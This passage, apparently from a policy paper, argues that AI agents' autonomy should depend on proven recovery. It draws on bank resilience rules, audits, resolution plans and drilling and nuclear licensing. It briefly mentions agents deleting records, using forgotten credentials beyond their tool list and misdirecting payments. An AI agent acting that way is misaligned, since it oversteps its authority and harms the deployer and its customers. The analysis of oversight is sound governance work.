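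A Type I SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether those controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. If a company's procedure requires a trial restore every quarter, the accountant would review the procedure for a Type I report, and for a Type II report would also look for evidence that the restores took place.

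A recovery condition would need at least the Type II approach, but a standard Type II report might not satisfy it. The company decides which categories to include beyond security, so a report may omit availability, which contains the criteria on recovery testing. The accountant also tests the controls that the company has described, so a company that aims to restore its records within three days can pass by meeting that target, even if its agent could do unacceptable damage in an hour. A recovery condition would have to specify the scenarios and measures, leaving the company less choice.

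Examiners' work also needs to be checked. Accountants do this by reviewing one another's work, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the profession's US peer review board has issued guidance on identifying risks in SOC 2 engagements.

### Who could do this work now

Several firms already audit agents, mainly under AIUC-1, the certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that Cursor holds. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the customer fix gaps in its policies and technical set-up. It then tests the system for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, after which an independent auditor decides whether the system conforms. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. The British standards body BSI also offers the certification in its *AIUC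 Agentic AI Certification*.

These auditors have much of the access a recovery audit needs, but their technical tests, like those for Cursor's certificate, cover the product and not its user's ability to recover. KPMG (2026) cited more than 900 tests, including for hallucinations and prompt injection, when it announced a certificate for one of its own agent platforms.

A newer offering from the American Institute of CPAs and AIUC comes closer. It pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. SOC 2 covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers the agent, so an auditor doing both could add a timed drill involving the organisation and the agent together. KPMG also expects forthcoming revisions to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

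The Journal of Accountancy notes that developers rarely give outsiders access to check their proprietary software. This hinders an audit of recovery less than an audit of the model, because the auditor needs the deployer's logs, backups and staff and can treat the model as a sealed component that sometimes fails. Suppliers can still limit what the auditor learns. An auditor visiting PocketOS before the deletion could have learned about Railway's disaster backups only from Railway.

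#### The White House accord

The current US push for AI auditors concerns developers. Companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

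Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments or what independence requires, though she runs Schellman and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then reviews them. The same question would arise for deployers, who may naturally turn to the consultancy that installed the agent to audit it.

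Anthropic, one of the signatories, reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Employee-like access would suit a recovery audit, because an auditor inside the company can choose what to test instead of waiting for the company to supply evidence.

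The accord overlaps with a recovery condition when developers run agents in their own operations. They have promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which could cover incidents like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A deployer that only buys access to a model has no duty under the accord. Regulators already require banks, unlike other deployers, to test how they would recover from disruption.

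## Bank resilience rules and their application to AI agents

UK banks must set a limit on how long each of their important services may be disrupted. Since 31 March 2025 they have also had to be able to recover within that limit. The rules already contain much of what a recovery condition would need, because each firm must state its limit in advance, test whether it can meet it, and keep records that a regulator can ask to see.

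Two regulators wrote the resilience rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, explains its rules in a supervisory statement called SS1/21. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and markets. Its *Building operational resilience* (2021) sets out parallel rules that also cover payment firms and exchanges. Both regulators assume that disruption will happen, so their rules concentrate on response and recovery.

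### How a bank sets its limit

A firm starts by listing its important business services, which are those it provides to outside users and whose disruption could threaten the firm, the financial system or consumers. The list has to be specific. For example, the FCA treats access to an online mortgage account as one service, but providing mortgages as a collection of services. Payroll does not qualify because its users work for the firm, but the firm still has to consider payroll if an important service depends on it.

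For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it may allow. The tolerance must include a length of time, such as 24 hours, or a deadline, such as the end of the day. The firm can add other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions. The PRA tells firms to ignore how likely a disruption is when they set the tolerance, so a bank cannot allow itself longer because a failure seems improbable. The tolerance must also hold at the busiest times.

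The two regulators set the limit at different points. The PRA sets it where further disruption would threaten the firm's soundness, an insurer's policyholders or, for larger firms, UK financial stability. The FCA sets it at the first point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten market integrity. In one PRA example, a firm that looks after securities for asset managers judges that disruption would harm its customers after six hours and threaten its own soundness after eight. The firm may focus on the six-hour limit if it can show that its recovery arrangements and tests also satisfy the eight-hour one.

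The FCA describes intolerable harm as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover, for instance because the firm cannot put a client back in the correct financial position. The firm should be able to repair any lesser harm without lasting effects. Firms usually state their tolerances in hours, but the FCA's test concerns whether harm can be repaired, so it is similar to reversal coverage.

Three fictional firms illustrate how the FCA expects this to work:

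| Firm | Service | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic money firm with over 8 million retail customers | Payments from an e-wallet | 2 hours | Some customers have no card and no other way to reach their money |
| Insurance intermediary | Handling motor claims | 2 days | Customers may need a courtesy car soon after an accident |
| Asset manager | Generating orders when clients invest or withdraw | No single time, but an existing £30 million threshold for payouts on trade errors | The service depends on several linked systems, and an incorrect order can lose money |

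Real firms also choose their own figures. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for sector-wide benchmarks, but the FCA decided that firms were best placed to judge. That approach suits an industry whose members range from insurers to stock exchanges, but it would work less well for a recovery condition, because deployers could set themselves generous limits.

### Mapping and testing

The firm then maps each service, documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information it depends on. The map has to include suppliers, and the firm remains responsible if a supplier causes it to miss its tolerance. If a supplier will not provide enough information to show that the firm can stay within tolerance, the FCA expects the firm to review the arrangement and change it where necessary. A company in PocketOS's position would have had to ask where its hosting company kept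 the backups.

Next, the firm tests whether it could stay within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA lists five kinds to consider. One is the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data, which an AI agent might also cause. The others are the loss of facilities or key people, the loss of a supplier, disruption at other firms, and the loss of technology. A firm can make a scenario harder by removing more resources at once or by removing one for longer.

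The fictional insurance intermediary finds two problems this way. Its contact centre provider relies on a foreign subcontractor that cannot restore the systems within two days, and the firm has too few staff to clear the backlog of cases left by the disruption. The firm revises its contract with the provider and arranges to train extra call handlers straight after an outage. A deployer that suspends a faulty agent could also face a backlog it lacks the staff to clear, since somebody has to do the agent's work.

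The asset manager's test is even closer to an agent's failure because no system goes down. The firm creates an inaccurate order during high market volatility, models the cost of correcting it in simulated market conditions, and finds a significant loss. Too few staff were available to notice the error, and the use of several trading platforms made the problem worse, so the firm improves its monitoring and reduces the number of platforms.

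The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to miss their tolerance, because it helps managers and supervisors to know where recovery becomes impossible. Firms that change their operations more often should test more often.

The rules are less demanding about the form of the test. A firm may use a paper exercise, a simulation or its live systems, so some of its evidence of compliance may be only a written assessment. The FCA considered industry-wide tests but did not introduce them, partly because some firms might aim only to pass. It also dropped a proposal for yearly testing. Firms must instead test after a material change, after making improvements in response to an earlier test, and otherwise regularly.

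Each firm records its tolerances, test results and remaining weaknesses in a self-assessment, which its board approves. The firm does not have to submit the document, but it must keep every version for at least six years and give it to the FCA on request. This works better than an ordinary self-declaration because a supervisor already knows the firm, can ask for the test records and can act on what it finds, but most companies that deploy agents have no such supervisor.

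### What happens when a bank falls short

A bank that finds it cannot meet a tolerance has to fix the weakness, and the PRA expects it to plan a fix as quick as the potential damage from a disruption requires. The FCA expects the bank to report any failure to meet a tolerance. In extreme scenarios, the board may decide that missing a tolerance is acceptable, provided it can explain its reasoning to supervisors. The bank normally keeps offering the service throughout.

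These rules therefore set a standard that every firm in scope must meet, but they do not vary a firm's permissions according to how well it can recover. A bank that can restore payments in ten minutes gains no wider permissions than one that needs the full two hours. Some other banking rules come closer to varying permissions in this way, including those on resolution plans, which set out how authorities could deal with a failing bank.

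The FCA can give a firm individual guidance on what to improve. If the two still disagree after discussion, the FCA can consider using sections 55J and 55L of the Financial Services and Markets Act to require specific steps. Section 55J also allows it to vary or cancel the firm's permission. But these powers are a last resort for a firm that is already operating, while a recovery condition would require the evidence before the agent received its authority.

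The difference makes sense because rationing permission is a more practical remedy for agents than for banks. If a regulator stopped a bank from taking payments because it had failed a recovery test, customers would suffer the disruption that the rules exist to prevent. A deployer that fails a drill can usually keep the service going by having people approve the agent's actions again. This takes time and money, but does much less harm than closing the service.

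### The EU and Basel versions

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, is more detailed about computer systems. Under Article 12, a financial firm sets two objectives for each function. The recovery time objective is how soon the function should work again. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the firm can accept losing, expressed as a length of time. A firm that copies its database every four hours could lose up to four hours of data. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so that backup alone could not have met a recovery point objective shorter than three months.

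When a firm restores a backup using its own systems, Article 12 of DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the source system. The firm must also test its restore procedures periodically and, after a real incident, check and reconcile the recovered data. These duties partly overlap with the backup tests in a recovery condition, but DORA does not mention an agent's credentials, so a deployer would still need to check that its agent could not reach the separate system indirectly.

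DORA also requires the more significant firms, which the authorities select, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers' methods against the firm's live systems. In a version adapted for AI agents, testers could take over an agent's credentials to see whether the deployer's staff notice and contain the intrusion.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in March 2021. The seven principles cover governance, operational risk, continuity planning and testing, dependencies, suppliers, incidents, and technology. They have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The committee defines "tolerance for disruption" as the level of disruption a bank is willing to accept in severe but plausible scenarios. The UK rules are stricter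 on this point because they tie the limit to a particular harm and leave less to what the bank will accept. If similar rules applied to AI agents, this difference would matter a great deal to people who are harmed by a failure but have no contract with the deployer.

DORA and the Basel principles, like the UK rules, require all the firms they cover to prepare and do not normally give more freedom to those that recover faster.

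### Whether the rules have reduced outages

The best public figures on bank outages come from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which asked nine of the largest UK banks and building societies for their records. In March 2025 it reported 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, with at least 803 hours of unplanned outages. That averages about 89 hours per firm over the 26 months, and about five hours per incident.

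This total is weak evidence for or against the rules. Firms had three years, until 31 March 2025, to meet their tolerances, and the whole period fell before that deadline. The total also combines incidents of very different severity, since an outage may affect every customer or only one part of an app. An average outage of five hours would break the fictional e-money firm's two-hour limit but fall well within the insurance intermediary's two days. Judging the rules would require knowing how often firms missed their tolerances before and after the deadline, but firms do not generally publish those limits.

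An impact tolerance applies to a single disruption, and the PRA tells firms not to take frequency into account. A bank with a two-hour tolerance could therefore have 50 outages of an hour and fifty minutes, almost 92 hours in all, without exceeding it. This gap would be worse for an agent, which may make small mistakes every day. A limit on each failure would need a second limit on the total over a month or a year.

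The main enforcement case concerns TSB, a UK bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the platform had technical failures that disrupted branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December 2018 and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined it £48.65 million for failures in managing operational risk, including outsourcing risk.

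The regulators relied on general rules about risk management, because the tolerance rules did not exist in 2018. The case shows that regulators will punish poor preparation, and that a bank cannot pass the blame to its supplier. But the fine came more than four and a half years after the failure. The prospect of such a fine may encourage banks to prepare, but a recovery condition would have required TSB to prove before the migration that it could recover.

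### An impact tolerance for an agent

The steps of the UK regime carry over to agents fairly well:

| Step | For a payment service | For an agent that handles payments |
|---|---|---|
| Name what could fail | Customers paying from their e-wallets | Each type of action the agent takes without approval |
| Set a limit | Two hours without the service | A containment time and a maximum loss left unrepaired |
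| Map dependencies | Staff, software, data centres and suppliers | Also the agent's tools, credentials and backups, and any service that could keep acting after it stops |
| Test | The cloud provider fails | The agent sends wrong payments while every system works |
| Respond to a failed test | Plan and make improvements | Also reduce the agent's permitted autonomy until it passes |

The second row needs the most adaptation, because a bank's tolerance mostly concerns a lost service, while an agent can do harm with every service running. The FCA's fictional e-money firm processes about 3 million transactions a day. A quarter of them, 750,000 a day or roughly 520 a minute, are for UK users. Two different two-hour failures would each affect the 62,500 UK payments the firm normally processes in that time.

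In the first case, the app is down for two hours, which is the firm's limit. Customers cannot make any of those payments, and some miss a bill, but most can pay later. In the second, the app works normally, with no downtime, but an agent sends 1% of the payments, or 625, to the wrong accounts. If the average payment is £80, that comes to £50,000.

Suppose the firm has shown in drills that it can recover 60% of such money, and that it sets £5,000 as the most its customers may be left without. Using the containment formula and multiplying by the share that the firm cannot repair gives the unrepaired loss:

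$$H = r \times w \times \ell \times T \times (1 - u)$$

Here $u$ is the share of the loss that the firm can undo, and the other symbols mean the same as in the containment formula. With these invented figures for the error, the payment size and the recovery rate, the unrepaired loss grows by about £167 a minute ($521 \times 0.01 \times 80 \times 0.4$) and reaches £5,000 after 30 minutes. The two-hour tolerance for an outage would have allowed four times that loss.

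Both regulators want a tolerance to hold at peak times. If the firm handles three times as many payments at the end of the month, it has only ten minutes to contain the agent. A time limit caps the loss only if the rate of work is also fixed, so an agent's limit has to include a maximum loss or number of actions as well as a time.

#### How far the existing rules reach

The UK rules do address harm of this kind. The PRA states that a service which continues without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, and it expects firms to test recovery for integrity as well as availability. It also accepts that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that its data are correct. The rules require only a time measure, but the asset manager's £30 million threshold for trade errors is a limit on loss.

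The rules cannot determine when a firm learns that something is wrong. Customers report an outage within minutes because they cannot pay, but a misdirected payment may go unnoticed until someone checks a statement. A bank could record perfect service for days before discovering that it had been outside its tolerance. For an agent, the time limit therefore has to run from the first harmful action, as containment time does, and the deployer has to test detection by staging errors that set off no obvious alarm.

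If the e-money firm cannot process payments without its agent, suspending the agent also takes the service down. The firm then has two hours to restore a safe service with staff, older software or a repaired agent. It must meet this limit as well as containing the agent before the unrepaired loss exceeds £5,000.

A bank might leave an agent it suspects is faulty running to stay within the second limit. The rules discourage this, because the FCA does not count a firm as within tolerance if it resumes a compromised service. A firm may resume a degraded service only if it has checked that doing so is safe and that the benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed. But a manager who only suspects a fault has to choose between causing an outage that everyone will notice and letting a possible error continue. At Knight Capital, staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. A bank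 could make the choice easier by keeping a way to process payments without the agent and practising the switch to it.

#### Agents outside the important services

The list of important services would leave out many agents. A coding agent serves the bank's own staff, so its work is an internal service, which the bank has to consider only where an important service depends on it. A complete map of those dependencies would include an agent with access to the payment software, but a map drawn from the official tool list could omit an agent that had found a forgotten credential. A recovery condition should therefore start with what each agent can reach, then identify the services it could affect.

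The Bank of England has warned that agents at different institutions could amplify market swings if they respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. Their combined selling could push prices down even if each bank had its agents under control and all its services running. Setting a tolerance for each firm, whether for agents or for services, gives little protection against that. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has argued that more capable agents could require changes to financial regulation.

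### What financial authorities say about agents

Financial authorities have so far mostly asked firms to apply existing duties to their agents. The broadest document is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published for consultation on 10 June 2026, with comments due by 22 July. It lists 12 practices that financial institutions can choose from, which the FSB says are not an international standard.

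Four of the practices concern the whole organisation: board oversight, a risk management framework, clear responsibilities, and the ability to learn and adapt. Six concern particular uses of AI. A firm should assess how important and risky each use is, choose a suitable system, manage its data, understand how far it can explain the results, monitor performance, and arrange human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and suppliers.

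Of the FSB's 12 practices, the one on human oversight comes closest to a rule about autonomy. The FSB wants oversight to reflect how autonomous, complex, risky, important and explainable each use is. It covers recovery separately, through plans for supplier failure and exercises that include AI-related cyber scenarios. None of the practices, as the FSB summarises them, makes an agent's autonomy depend on what the firm has shown it can repair. A firm could follow them by adding supervision to a risky agent without ever rehearsing how to reverse the agent's mistakes.

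The FCA addressed agents more directly in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent.

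Real-time controls would shorten the time needed to contain a failure, and requiring them to work under stress fits the finding that stop commands slow down when a system is busy. But Albu reports no required containment time and no test of whether a firm can reverse what its agent has done. The regulator also asks firms to prepare for customers' own agents by working out what an agent may do, whether to accept its payment instructions, and what liability they would take on by accepting them. A bank that pays out on a mistaken instruction from a customer's agent may have to help repair a failure that it could neither detect nor stop.

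Among authorities, the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre, has published the reasoning that most resembles the case for a recovery condition. The DFSA wrote *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper on cyber resilience, with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, and it does not represent the regulator's policy. The paper analyses the deployed system, of which the model's capability is only one part. It considers what the system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it could affect.

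The DFSA paper also sets a goal of "trusted recovery", which means restoring critical operations with confidence in the identities, systems, data and transaction records behind them. To meet it, the e-money firm would have to know, besides restarting its app, which of its 62,500 payments were wrong and whether the agent's credentials were still safe to use. This standard deals with the integrity problem better than a time limit does, but "confidence" is hard to measure. A recovery condition would have to turn it into checks with a definite result, such as reconciling every payment against the receiving banks' records.

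The paper notes that a defensive action taken to contain a failure can protect one institution but amplify disruption when many take it at once, particularly if they depend on the same infrastructure, models or identity services. If a fault appeared in a model that several banks used, each bank might sensibly switch off its agents, and together the shutdowns could interrupt payments across a market. Drills at individual firms would not detect this risk, so regulators would have to run some joint exercises to test whether the banks could all fall back on staff or older systems at the same time.

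### How much autonomy UK firms allow

The Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms about their agents in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

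| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Work with conditional autonomy, needing approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

These shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. At least some of the 80% of firms that use agents to make recommendations also appear further down the table. If all the shares refer to the 105 firms, the 2% represents about two firms, too few to show how agents perform with broad autonomy.

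Firms are also careful about where they use agents. Productivity and coding agents are the most common. No more than 9% of respondents used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Agents are spreading faster in automated customer messaging, where 16% of firms used them and 34% either used them or planned to.

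Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. Monitoring matters most for containment, because a firm that does not watch an agent may learn of the agent's mistakes only when a customer notices them. The regulators caution that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

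Banks have unusually detailed duties to recover from failure, yet hardly any of the firms surveyed give agents broad autonomy. One explanation is that their recovery tests were designed for outages and give managers little confidence that they could reverse an agent's wrong payments. Another is that the rules give banks no extra freedom for recovering well, so managers have no reason to relax approvals after a successful test. Firms could equally be limiting autonomy because they doubt the agents' competence or fear liability. The survey results reported so far cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the regulators could begin to do so by asking firms which of their agents' failures they had rehearsed and comparing the answers with how much autonomy those agents have.

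Dependence on suppliers makes rehearsal harder. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships with such providers, according to DIGIT. A bank's drill may depend on records or backups that only a supplier can produce, and a failure at one provider could interrupt recovery at many banks at once.

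Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The test will examine how firms and the sector respond to incidents and restore affected services. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules.

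The plans mostly concern attacks and the disruption they cause. A scenario in which attackers use AI to take a payment system offline would test whether banks can restore a lost service, which they have been preparing to do since 2022. The Bank could learn more about agents by adding a scenario in which an agent misdirects payments while every system keeps running, and timing how long each firm takes to notice.

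## Rules that withhold permission until recovery is shown

A UK bank that fails a recovery test has to fix the weakness, but it normally keeps its permissions in the meantime. Some other regulators don't let a company start an activity or expand until it has shown it could deal with a failure. US authorities have applied such rules to large banks, stockbrokers, oil companies, a nuclear power station and airlines.

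### Resolution plans and Wells Fargo

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, requires large bank holding companies to write a plan, often called a living will, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and without wider damage. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, review the plans together. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks.

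In a letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) listed three deficiencies in its plan. The plan assumed that the FDIC would run Wells Fargo's main bank as a temporary "bridge" bank and sell it in regional units. But the company had not finished identifying the services those units shared, so a buyer could not have known which ones it needed to keep a unit running. The company's criteria for simplifying its corporate structure were too vague to lead to action. The plan also contained material errors, including figures for liquid assets that did not support its assumption that the bank had failed.

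By 1 October, Wells Fargo had to list every critical service, map where each one supported its operations, and set out the key staff and technology for each regional unit. It also had to show that it now checked its plans for errors. The other four banks corrected their plans, but Wells Fargo fixed only the deficiency concerning errors and oversight. On 13 December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). CNN (2016) reported that officials said the restrictions were unrelated to the scandal over the bank's sales practices.

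If Wells Fargo's revised resolution plan fell short again in March 2017, the regulators would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their level of 30 September 2016. After two years, they could order it to sell parts of the business. Neither step proved necessary, and the Federal Reserve and FDIC lifted the limits already in place on 24 April, just over four months after they began (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*, such limits end on the day the regulators agree that a revised plan has remedied the deficiencies, so a company can shorten the restrictions by fixing its plan sooner.

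This comes close to a recovery condition. The limits left existing customers' services alone and blocked only new expansion, which could have made the company even harder to break up.

The regulators can impose such limits only if both find a plan deficient. In 2024 the FDIC judged a weakness in Citigroup's plan to be a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it only a "shortcoming", which is less serious. When the two disagree, the milder finding prevails (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024), so Citigroup avoided the process that had led to Wells Fargo's limits. A recovery condition with more than one judge would also need a rule for disagreements. If the milder finding prevailed and was wrong, the people exposed to the agent would bear the consequences.

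#### Plans that nobody has carried out

Wells Fargo had its restrictions lifted after improving a document, without having to separate a region and show that it could operate alone. According to regreport.info's *Report outlines progress agency has made toward using expanded resolution powers* (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, acknowledged in 2024 that the agency had never carried out an orderly resolution of one of the largest US banks. He said people would question whether it could until it did.

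The bank failures of 2023 gave critics of resolution plans more evidence. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, Gould (2026) points out that neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its plan. Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and used to draft such plans. He describes them as a compliance exercise and says they are too long to use in a crisis.

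Neither failure is a clean test. Gruenberg noted that the Swiss authorities had a resolution of Credit Suisse ready but preferred a sale to UBS with public support. SVB's plan came under a separate FDIC rule for individual banks. American Banker's *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork* states that the FDIC had not finished its first review of the latest plans when SVB collapsed. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency lacked some of the staff and technology it needed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024). A bank could therefore have met every requirement and still depended on an agency that was unprepared to handle its failure, much as a deployer may depend on its hosting company.

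Gould also objects that in 2016 the regulators failed banks for not meeting expectations they had never published. Whoever sets a recovery condition for AI agents could avoid this complaint by publishing the standard for passing before assessing any deployer.

Regulators have tried to shift their focus from documents to capabilities. In 2022 the OCC warned that passing "a paper test" was not enough. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) values a bank's ability to produce an accurate list of key employees on the day it fails more than the list in its plan. Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, also wants banks to be able to quickly set up a virtual data room, an online collection of records that lets potential buyers examine a failed bank and make an offer.

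In June 2026 the FDIC proposed ending compulsory capability tests under its separate rule for individual banks. A large bank that passed a voluntary data room test would instead pay 0.5 basis points (0.005%) less for deposit insurance, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). A bank that pays premiums on $200 billion would save $10 million a year. The discount would give banks a reason to prove that they can recover, but a bank could still skip the test and pay the full premium. An insurer of AI agents could offer a similar discount, though it would not protect anyone from a deployer that turned it down.

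### The market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Rule 15c3-5, 2010) set conditions for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's identifier without any checks. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule* explains that the rule banned this "naked" access. A broker's controls must now block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, according to Courthouse News.

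*Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes how a broker judges its own controls. The broker tests them periodically, and its chief executive relies on those tests to certify the controls each year. The rule does not require an examiner to approve the controls before the broker trades, and the main penalty for poor controls comes after a failure.

Brokers had to comply from July 2011, although the SEC (2011) reported that three industry groups wanted more time to meet some of the requirements. The rule applied to Knight Capital a year later, when its router ran out of control for 45 minutes, so the duty to have controls had not ensured that they worked.

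The rule is still a useful model because it requires an automatic limit on exposure. If that limit is connected to the system that acts, it stops an agent at a fixed loss without waiting for staff to notice a problem. The limit does not repair the damage, however, so a deployer could satisfy an equivalent rule for agents with no reversal coverage.

### Drilling permits after the 2010 Gulf spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The industry had no equipment ready to cap a well that deep. The MMS, then the offshore regulator, announced in its *Moratorium NTL* (2010) that for six months it would not consider permits for wells in more than 500 feet of water. Companies already drilling had to secure their wells at the next safe opportunity.

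The Interior Department (2010) replaced this in July with a suspension due to end on 30 November. It chose the date partly because the work at Macondo could affect the supply of containment equipment for another spill. It lifted the suspension early, on 12 October, but the law firm Jackson Walker (2010) advised clients that they still had to meet new rules before resuming drilling.

In November, the regulator began assessing whether each applicant had access to equipment that could contain a blowout on the seabed, and could deploy it. The Interior Department announced that a company official also had to sign a statement that the company complied with all regulations, including a new drilling safety rule.

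BOEMRE's *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout* describes how the regulator, by then renamed, assessed operators. The operator first calculated how much oil would escape each day in the worst case, with every productive reservoir flowing into an open well. It could use any suitable software, and BOEMRE checked the result with its own simulations. The operator then described its equipment, such as capping stacks (heavy valves that seal a well), capture ships and underwater robots. An operator that proposed only a capping stack had to explain why closing the well would not force oil out through the surrounding seabed.

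When a company changed its drilling permit, BOEMRE required it to repeat the demonstration for the same operation only if its containment resources had changed. This avoided a full review after every small revision.

BOEMRE required stronger evidence about prevention than about containment. Operators had to give 72 hours' notice of certain tests of a blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well before oil escapes, so that an inspector could watch at least one. For containment, they mostly submitted information. In 2012 BOEMRE's successor, BSEE, tested containment in a drill in which Shell and an industry containment company lowered a capping stack nearly 7,000 feet to a simulated wellhead. *NTL 2010-N10* (2010), the notice that introduced the containment check, has since expired, but regulations adopted in 2016 kept the requirement for containment equipment.

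Many operators rely on the same few capping stacks. This is sensible while blowouts are rare and unrelated, but deployers whose agents use the same model may have failures at the same time. If those deployers all relied on one recovery contractor, each could pass its own assessment and still have to wait for help.

### Shoreham

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning a condition of a reactor's operating licence. From 1980, the NRC could issue a licence only after finding "reasonable assurance" that the authorities and the plant's owner could protect people nearby. They needed detailed plans, including plans for any evacuation, for the area within about ten miles of the plant.

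The Long Island Lighting Company was by then far along in building a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and advise the public, but state courts held that it had no authority to perform these police functions.

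The dispute continued after the company rehearsed the plan in a full exercise in 1986. Federal officials observed the exercise, and an NRC licensing board later found that it had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could assume state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they refused to plan for one. The NRC had already allowed the reactor to run at up to 5% of full power, and it granted a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial operation.

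Supporters of the plant see the case as evidence that a local government can use recovery planning to veto a project it opposes. The county could answer that the people who would have had to evacuate were entitled to a say, and that work inside the plant could not widen the roads. Either way, the company spent most of the money before it knew whether it would get the cooperation its recovery plan needed. A deployer that relies on a bank or hosting company to reverse its agent's mistakes should get that company's commitment to do so before reorganising its business around the agent.

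### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the aircraft's one-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under a system called ETOPS. The limit gives the crew a fixed time to recover from an engine failure by landing elsewhere.

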